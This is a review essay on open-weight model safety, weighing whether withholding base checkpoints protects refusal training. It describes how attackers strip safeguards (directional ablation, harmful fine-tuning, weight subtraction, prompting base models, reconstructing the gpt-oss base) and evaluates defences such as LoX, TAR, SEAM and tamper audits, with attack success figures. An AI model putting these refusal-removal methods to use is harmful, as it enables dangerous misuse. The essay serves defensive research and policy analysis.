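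Mistral's original instruct checkpoint already answered half the harmful requests, so its weight difference may contain little safety training to protect. A filter based on that difference can't be expected to make the model safer than the developer did.

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can also avoid the damage without using the base checkpoint. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each task's training data and trained the model to match the original model's output probabilities on those examples. Llama then had an attack success rate of 4.9 percent and refused 74.9 percent of the harmless questions, both close to the original model's rates. This method looks more dependable than Safe LoRA, but it needs extra data and must be applied during training.

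### Strengthening the difference before release

None of these filters stops an attacker, who would simply leave them out. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, instead change the model before anyone else can fine-tune it. Their method, low-rank extrapolation, takes the change $\Delta W$ that safety training made to a weight matrix and amplifies its strongest directions:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W.$$

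The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ main output directions of $\Delta W$. The value of $k$ is the smallest number of directions that makes the base model as safe as the fully trained one, to within one percentage point.

For the main experiment, they safety-trained the Llama 2 7B base themselves, using DPO on 65,600 human preference pairs. Six directions per matrix were enough. Before fine-tuning, they set $\alpha$ to 1.25, which makes the change along those six directions 2.25 times as large and leaves the rest as it was. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, the attack success rate was 52 percent without LoX and 7 percent with it. After fine-tuning on Pure Bad, which contains only harmful examples, it was 63 percent without LoX and 9 percent with it.

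The LoX experiments also varied the model and the amount of safety training. Each cell gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, first without LoX and then with it. In identity shifting, a few examples teach the model to see itself as an assistant that always obeys.

| Model and safety training | School mathematics (%) | Ordinary instructions, Alpaca (%) | Identity shifting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
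| Llama 2 7B, 22,500 pairs | 47 → 13 | 69 → 56 | 69.3 → 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, 65,600 pairs | 11 → 0 | 32 → 9 | 84.3 → 42.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 22,500 pairs | 12 → 10 | 80 → 77 | 48.3 → 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 65,600 pairs | 22 → 10 | 69 → 66 | 36.6 → 3.3 |

LoX usually helped, and it lowered mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning by no more than about one point. But the benefit varied widely. Identity shifting still succeeded 42 percent of the time against the main model, and LoX made it more successful against the Llama model with less safety training. On Mistral, LoX gave almost no protection against fine-tuning on Alpaca.

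Heavier fine-tuning also weakened the protection. When Perin and colleagues trained for longer on Dolly and picked the most helpful version of each model, the attack success rate was 60 percent without LoX and 33 percent with it. When they fine-tuned on mathematics, LoX gave no benefit at the highest learning rate they tried.

Six directions may not be the best choice. With 100 directions, identity shifting succeeded only 7.3 percent of the time. Amplifying the whole of $\Delta W$ worked less well and made the model produce nonsense sooner. Hu and colleagues found much the same when they scaled up the full base-to-instruct difference.

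### Why LoX might work

Perin and colleagues think that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the main directions of safety training. This is nearly the reverse of the idea behind Safe LoRA, which treats changes outside those directions as the dangerous ones. As evidence, they measure how much of the total weight change lies along the main directions:

$$R = \frac{\lVert U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}.$$

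$R$ fell after fine-tuning in every model, and it generally fell further in the models that lost more safety. The calculation after fine-tuning includes the fine-tuning update in the total change.

A fall in $R$ doesn't show whether fine-tuning cancelled some of the safety training or just added something else, though. If safety training changes the weights by (1, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 1), then $R$ for the first direction falls from 1 to 0.71 even though fine-tuning left that part of the change untouched.

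Their other explanation fits better with earlier evidence. They mapped how attack success varied as the model's weights changed, and found that the ordinary safety-trained version sat in a narrow valley, where a small change could make it unsafe. LoX moved the model to a wider, flatter region, so the same fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe. This region is similar to the "safety basin" described by Peng and colleagues.

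### An attacker who has the base checkpoint

LoX doesn't hide the directions it amplifies. Anyone with the base and the published checkpoint can subtract one from the other and decompose the difference. Amplification increases the largest singular values without changing any of the directions, so the decomposition returns the same ones the developer used.

The attackers in Perin and colleagues' main experiments fine-tune the model without using this information, so those results don't show how well LoX would withstand an attacker who did. Perin and colleagues argue that such an attacker already has an unsafe model, the base checkpoint, and so has no reason to reverse LoX. This argument is less convincing for an ordinary release, because the instruct checkpoint can do many things the base can't, and an attacker may want to weaken its refusals and keep everything else.

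LoX may also offer little protection against directional ablation, which removes everything the model writes along a direction, no matter how large. If the changes LoX amplifies act through the refusal direction, amplifying them shouldn't help.

It's also unclear how well LoX would work on an ordinary instruct checkpoint. Perin and colleagues' $\Delta W$ came from a single round of preference training. The weight difference in a normal release reflects a much broader mixture of training, and its strongest directions may have little to do with refusals.

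### Training against attacks

Some developers try to make refusals durable during training instead of adjusting the weights afterwards. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) imitates an attacker at each step. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and updates the real model so that the next attack will work less well. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It trains the model so that

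$$\cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{harmful}},\ \nabla L_{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

is as low as possible, where $L$ is the error on each kind of text. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, any step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

Both methods assume that an attacker will fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested them against two well-known attacks that involve no training. One is abliteration, and the other supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. On Llama 3.1 8B, supplying the opening words added at most nine percentage points to the attack success rate of the defended models, but abliteration did much more:

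| Test set | Defence | No attack (%) | One edit, chosen in advance (%) | Best of many edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 58 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 84 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 30 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 8 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 40 | 77 |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of dozens of edited versions answers it. This measures the risk from an attacker who tries many models on each request, but it overstates how unsafe any one of them is. The figures for TAR are also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 62 percent on AdvBench and 33 percent on HarmBench for what should be the same search.

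SEAM gives little protection against abliteration. TAR gives more, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.0 to 47.4, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0. A developer is unlikely to release a model that has lost 20 points on this test, so TAR's extra protection may have little practical use in this form.

Kuo and colleagues found that three other defences, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, also remained vulnerable to abliteration. All five defences made fine-tuning attacks less successful, with TAR lowering the success rate by up to 26 points. The paper cites earlier studies in which small changes to the fine-tuning procedure defeated TAR and SEAM.

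Kuo and colleagues attribute these failures to the extensive knowledge of harmful subjects that a model retains from pre-training. The defences suppress this knowledge without removing it, so an attacker only has to get around the refusal.

### Training against ablation

One way to protect a model against abliteration is to include abliteration in its training. Kuo and colleagues do this with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each step, ART makes an abliterated copy of the model and updates the real model's weights so that such a copy is less likely to give harmful answers. It also trains the model on refusals in the usual way.

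On Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 percent. Adding it to SEAM lowered the rate from 80 to 64 percent, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76 to 55 percent. With ART alone, the model also refused 11 percent of harmless instructions, up from none. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART made abliteration less successful but didn't help against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43 percent of the time and abliteration 67 percent.

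Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make refusals depend less on a few components. They find the neurons that respond most differently to harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. They then fine-tune the model with preference optimisation while gradually switching those neurons off, starting with the most influential. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of them. Switching them all off at once would damage the model so badly that it would need far more retraining.

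Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested this on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They report that after the training, removing safety neurons rarely worked as an attack, even when the attacker removed three times as many. Directional ablation and ordinary jailbreak prompts also became less effective, although the training included neither. This suggests that spreading refusal across more of the network gives some general protection. But they exclude fine-tuning attacks, which an attacker with the weights could use instead.

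### Checking a checkpoint for tampering

Even if refusals can't be made permanent, it may still be possible to detect their removal. Thousands of people upload edited and fine-tuned models to public hubs, and users can't easily tell what has changed. A hub could test each model's refusals, but that means running every model, and a short test can miss a change that affects only one subject. Alternatively, the hub could compare each model's weights with those of a trusted reference.

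In *Cleave*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several such audits. The audits use the official release, normally the instruct checkpoint, as the reference. Comparing an edited instruct model with its base would mix the edit with everything the developer's post-training had changed. An auditor needs the base mainly for models fine-tuned from it.

The simplest audit measures how much the weights changed, but harmless fine-tuning often changes them more than tampering does. In one controlled comparison, removing refusals changed the weights by 3.0 percent on average, while ordinary LoRA training changed them by 4.2 percent. Another audit checks whether the change to a matrix lies along very few directions. Both abliteration and LoRA produce such changes, so a merged LoRA can look just like a deliberate edit.

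Huang and colleagues' audit looks for two more specific signs. Abliteration removes the same output direction from several matrices in a layer, while ordinary fine-tuning has no reason to change them all along one direction. It also subtracts something that was already in the weights. Let $u$ be the main output direction of a change $\Delta W$ and $W_0$ the reference matrix. The audit calculates

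$$s = \max\!\left(0,\ -\frac{(u^{\top}\Delta W)\cdot(u^{\top}W_0)}{\lVert u^{\top}\Delta W\rVert\ \lVert u^{\top}W_0\rVert}\right).$$

In the earlier abliteration example, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix wrote (2, 3) along it. The edit changes this by (−2, −3), exactly the opposite, so $s$ is 1. A LoRA update might instead change what the matrix writes along that direction by (3, −2), which is at right angles to (2, 3), so $s$ is 0. Both changes have rank one, and only this comparison with the reference distinguishes them.

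The final score combines these signs with a check for matrices that have lost a direction entirely. The team tried it on 44 public checkpoints from six model families, 23 with refusals removed and 21 with ordinary fine-tuning or merging:

| What the audit measures | Errors on the public checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | false alarms on 9 of 21 ordinary models |
| Loss of a direction in a matrix | false alarms on 17 of 21 ordinary models |
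| Concentration of the change in each matrix | missed 6 of 23 edited models |
| Huang and colleagues' combined score | none |

This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 13 percent, a sample of 21 ordinary models would still contain no false alarms about one time in 20. A hub that checks thousands of uploads needs a much more precise figure. The gap between edited and ordinary models was also narrower than in the team's controlled tests, where edited models scored close to 1. Among the public checkpoints, the lowest score for an edited model was 0.09 and the highest for an ordinary one was 0.03. The team that designed the audit also ran these tests.

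The audit takes less than 15 seconds per model on an ordinary processor. It doesn't work if the reference is unavailable or if someone has removed parts of the network, and large unrelated changes to the weights can hide an edit. It also detects only one kind of tampering. Fine-tuning on harmful examples to remove refusals changes the weights much as any other fine-tuning does, so the audit would probably miss it. A hub would still have to test how a model altered this way behaves.

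## Whether withholding the base checkpoint protects safeguards

Withholding the base checkpoint protects safeguards only if the base would let people do something harmful that they couldn't do about as easily without it. The known methods need different checkpoints:

| Checkpoints needed | Ways to get harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Instruct only | directional ablation; fine-tuning on harmful examples |
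| Base only | examples in the prompt; training an assistant that never learns to refuse |
| Both | subtracting or blending weights; contrasting the two models' output probabilities |

If a developer publishes only the instruct checkpoint, anyone can still use ablation or harmful fine-tuning on it. Publishing the base as well makes the other methods possible, so the value of withholding it depends on how much those methods add. The methods that need only a base also work with any other developer's base, many of which are already public.

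### The gpt-oss reconstruction

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight reasoning models with 117 and 21 billion parameters, without their base checkpoints. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a base-like version of the smaller model (VentureBeat, 2025). Morris reasoned that most of what the model learned in pre-training must still be in its weights, so a small low-rank update might turn it back into a plain text predictor. He trained 0.3 percent as many parameters as the model contains.

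The resulting model no longer wrote out its reasoning by default, and it gave instructions that the original refuses to give. It also reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word, so at least some memorised text had survived OpenAI's post-training. The model still sometimes answered as a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation, and it could still reason in the original chat format, though less well.

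Morris said the project had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", meaning the probabilities it gives to text, and had not recovered its weights. This distinction matters a great deal for anyone who wants the weight difference. If $BA$ is Morris's low-rank update, then

$$\theta_{\text{rebuilt}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + BA, \qquad \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{rebuilt}} = -BA.$$

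Subtracting the rebuilt model from the official one only gives Morris's update with the sign reversed. Researchers can't use that difference to study what OpenAI's post-training changed, and there is no reason to expect it to work as a chat vector.

An attacker who only wants a model that continues text without refusing can use the rebuilt model instead of the real base. Contrasting output probabilities requires only two models with the same vocabulary, so the rebuilt model could in principle replace the base there too, although nobody seems to have published a test of this. Withholding the base may therefore hinder researchers more than it hinders attackers.

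This evidence comes from one fairly small model and some short, informal tests. Morris reported no refusal rates, and outsiders can't measure the error in the reconstruction without the real base to compare it with.

### Misusing a base model through its prompt

Base models are bad at following instructions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tested whether this makes them safe to publish. They put examples of harmful requests and answers in the prompt before each new question, which requires no training. They used 240 harmful questions in eight categories, such as fraud and malware, and five base models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

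GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. The table gives the average of the five scores. The last column is for the chat version of each model after fine-tuning on harmful data.

| Model | Base, question only | Base, with examples | Chat model, harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
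| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a prompted base model can be as risky as a model fine-tuned for harm. The average scores are a poor measure of this risk, because an answer can be clear and accurate without helping with the request. With a different prompt, designed to make base models behave like aligned assistants, Llama 2 70B scored only 1.22 for relevance. Its average was still 3.29, higher than when it was given only the question, because its clarity and accuracy scores were almost perfect.

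Relevance alone is more informative because it measures how fully the answer does what the user asked. The prompted base models scored higher on relevance than the fine-tuned chat models in all five cases. But the chat models answered without examples, so the base models had the better prompt. GPT-4's judgment of an answer's accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the instructions in it would work.

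All five models date from 2023. Newer base models have often seen assistant-style data in pre-training, which should make them better at following requests but may also make them refuse more. Even so, a lack of assistant training clearly doesn't make a base checkpoint harmless.

### Removing safeguards from the instruct checkpoint

The alternative is to start from the instruct checkpoint, remove its refusals and keep the rest of the assistant. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how the danger from the resulting models changes with size. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples and by directional ablation, though they couldn't run ablation on the largest Llama.

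A direct test would check whether a model gives correct answers to truly dangerous questions, but publishing such a test would itself be a risk. The team therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking that are harmless in themselves. For willingness, they wrote 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and a judge model decided whether each response complied. They then multiplied the two:

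$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}.$$

The safety gap is the difference in this number before and after someone removes the safeguards.

On biology, accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama to about 85 percent for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, and models without safeguards complied with up to 95 percent. If the edit raises compliance from 5 to 95 percent at both sizes, accuracy multiplied by compliance rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The two models look almost equally safe before the edit, but the increase is about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest.

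This calculation understates the difference between small and large models. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Correcting for guessing changes accuracies of 55 and 85 percent to 40 and 80 percent, so the largest model can answer about twice as many questions without guessing as the smallest.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but fine-tuning made answers to ordinary trivia questions worse, usually by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Ablation had little effect on those answers. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because it complied with many more dangerous requests than the other models even before the edit.

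Dombrowski and colleagues note that two model families aren't enough to establish a general trend, and that the product is only a proxy. A model might pass a multiple-choice test and still fail to explain a dangerous procedure correctly.

Neither method of removing safeguards used a base checkpoint. The danger of removing them grows with the knowledge stored in the model, and the instruct checkpoint already contains that knowledge. A developer who publishes the instruct checkpoint therefore can't keep the knowledge from attackers by withholding the base.

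### How many edited models are in circulation

The best download figures come from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for names and descriptions that suggest someone has removed a model's safeguards. By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Repositories from five of those accounts received 61 percent of the downloads.

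That total is only slightly higher than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It counts downloads rather than people, and one person may download the same model many times. The total may be too low because download figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. It may also be too high because the search terms included "roleplay", which could have brought in models whose safeguards nobody tried to remove.

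Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe prompts. The models complied with an average of 80.0 percent of the prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for five official models. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones, which fits the finding that size affects a model's knowledge more than how easily its refusals can be removed.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates new edits from copies. It counts 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed versions of such models, most of them meant for ordinary computers. About 89 originals appeared each month until late 2025, when a tool that automates ablation came out, and about 338 a month appeared after that. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human labels.

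Hugging Face now hosts over 6,000 ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

Some counts treat base checkpoints as uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies 11,598 uncensored models, the most downloaded of which is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model with about 20 million downloads. At an average of 15,461 downloads per model, the total is about 179 million. Five plain base models in the top ten account for about 50 million of these, or 28 percent. Most people who downloaded those five probably wanted a base to build on, so the total is a bad estimate of demand for models without safeguards.

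These studies also give some idea of which methods people use. 10a Labs describes ablation, fine-tuning and merging with other models, and Lin and colleagues sort nearly all of the models they studied into similar groups. None of these methods requires both the base and instruct checkpoints of one model. Some people train a base model on conversations with the refusals removed, but any good base model works for that.

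These studies count uploaded checkpoints, so they can't rule out attacks that use both the base and instruct models. An attack that contrasts the two models' output probabilities, for example, creates no new checkpoint to upload.

### The case for withholding

Having both the base and instruct checkpoints makes possible one attack that neither allows alone. This attack, Emulated Disalignment, reverses the contrast between the two models' output probabilities. But it also worked with checkpoints from two Llama generations that share a vocabulary, and a rebuilt base might be good enough too. Withholding the base checkpoint would probably help most for a model with a new vocabulary and no public relatives, though an attacker could still switch to ablation.

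Access to the exact weight difference is less dangerous than it sounds. Subtracting all of it from the instruct model just gives the base model, and nobody has shown that subtracting part of it works better for an attacker than ablation.

A third concern is that the base has few safeguards, so an attacker can train it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse, and doesn't have to remove the developer's safety training. This would matter most for a model with much more knowledge than any base already available. But the instruct checkpoint has the same knowledge, so the base gives the attacker little extra as long as the instruct checkpoint's refusals are easy to remove.

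Withholding the base checkpoint would matter more if defences improved. Even if a developer made refusals survive both fine-tuning and ablation, attackers could train their own assistant from a published, unprotected base, so the developer would need to withhold it. No defence that researchers have tested so far is strong enough for this to be the deciding factor.

### The case for releasing

Research benefits most clearly from a published base. Comparing the refusal directions of the two Olmo 3 checkpoints, or training a crosscoder to find what post-training added, requires the developer's real base. A developer could allow some of this work by sharing the base privately with selected researchers, but the results would be harder for other groups to check, and the developer would decide who could do the research.

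Most defences that use the weight difference could exist without a public base checkpoint, which weakens the argument that publishing it helps defenders. Safe LoRA worked nearly as well with a degraded copy of the instruct model in place of the base. Developers would apply LoX before release, so only they need both checkpoints. Publishing both does make such defences easier for others to use and test.

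Withholding the base checkpoint has a greater effect on developers who adapt models to other languages. Without it, they can't use the chat vector and have to train the instruct checkpoint directly, as ElChat does. Adaptation is then harder but still possible.

The evidence doesn't point to a large increase in misuse from releasing the base, though supporters of withholding can fairly reply that none of these benefits would justify one. Attackers only need a model that behaves in a certain way, so they can easily use a substitute for the base, whereas researchers and people adapting models often need the actual weights, which have no good substitute.

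### What developers publish

The practice of releasing base checkpoints varies between developers, and sometimes within one. Google DeepMind's 2026 *Gemma 4 31B* model card describes the release of both pre-trained and instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek also published a base model alongside each of its two V4 models in 2026, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. The Allen Institute for AI went further with Olmo 3 in 2025 and published the checkpoints from every stage of training.

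The Chinese developer Moonshot AI included a base checkpoint in its collection page for *Kimi-K2* (2025), but its page for *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists a single checkpoint and no base. Low demand for base models may be part of the reason. The Kimi K2 base showed about 4,700 downloads in November 2025, compared with 96,300 for the first instruct version.

Alibaba published base checkpoints for smaller Qwen3 models but at first withheld the one for Qwen3-235B-A22B. According to the documentation for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, Moonshot therefore had to compare its own base model with the older Qwen2.5-72B. So withholding a base checkpoint also makes it harder for others to measure progress in pre-training.

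Developers don't always explain why they release or withhold a base model. DeepSeek doesn't say in its model card why it included the bases, and Moonshot doesn't say on its K2.5 page why it left one out. Safety is only one possible motive for withholding a base. A developer might also withhold a good one because it would help competitors build their own assistants.

Even a published pair may no longer give an exact weight difference. DeepSeek stores most of the V4 base in eight bits but the expert weights of the post-trained models in four. Four bits can represent only 16 values before scaling, so subtraction would mix the effects of training with rounding errors. If post-training changed most weights only slightly, the rounding could well hide the change. To study such a pair, researchers would need to get the post-trained weights at higher precision or compare activations.

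### Testing models with their safeguards removed

If people can easily remove a model's refusals, its developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that it could not withdraw access after release. It therefore fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, once for biology and chemistry and once for cyber attacks, using its own advanced training tools. Its safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's threshold for high capability.

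This test is better evidence about the risk of the release than the absence of a base checkpoint. An attacker who had the base would also have to train it, probably with worse tools than OpenAI's. But the test doesn't cover better attack methods developed later, and the weights will still be available then.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance the biological capabilities of open models. It found that on most tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without being fine-tuned itself. Comparing a release with existing open models is a reasonable way to estimate the risk it adds, but the standard becomes easier to meet as those models improve. A series of releases could greatly increase risk even if each one adds very little to the models before it.

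Other developers seem to have done less. As of 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models' dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models. They recommend testing every open model with and without its safeguards, since a test of the intact model mostly measures its refusals.

According to Michigan Public, the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before release. It adds that hosting sites can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes.

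Hosting limits can make edited models harder to find, but they come after copies have spread. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original, often under other accounts and on other sites, so deleting the original leaves the copies available. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, which suggests that acting against a few large distributors would achieve more than pursuing everyone who edits a model. Acting against distributors still wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

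### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biology knowledge, out of the gpt-oss pre-training data using filters built for an earlier model. Google DeepMind says it filtered child sexual abuse material, some personal information and content that breaks its safety policies out of Gemma 4's data.

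If harmful material is filtered out of the pre-training data, the model never learns it, so ablation can't recover it as it can after refusal training. Filtering also protects the base checkpoint, so a developer who filters well could publish both the base and instruct checkpoints without losing that protection.

Early research suggests that removing text related to biological weapons from a model's training data can reduce how often it gives dangerous information, according to Michigan Public. But much of the same biology is useful in medicine, so a filter strict enough to stop a weapons project could make the model worse for doctors and researchers. An attacker could also supply some of the missing material by fine-tuning the model or putting documents in the prompt.

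Cyber attacks are an even harder case because finding and exploiting software flaws takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing software, and no developer is likely to filter those skills out.
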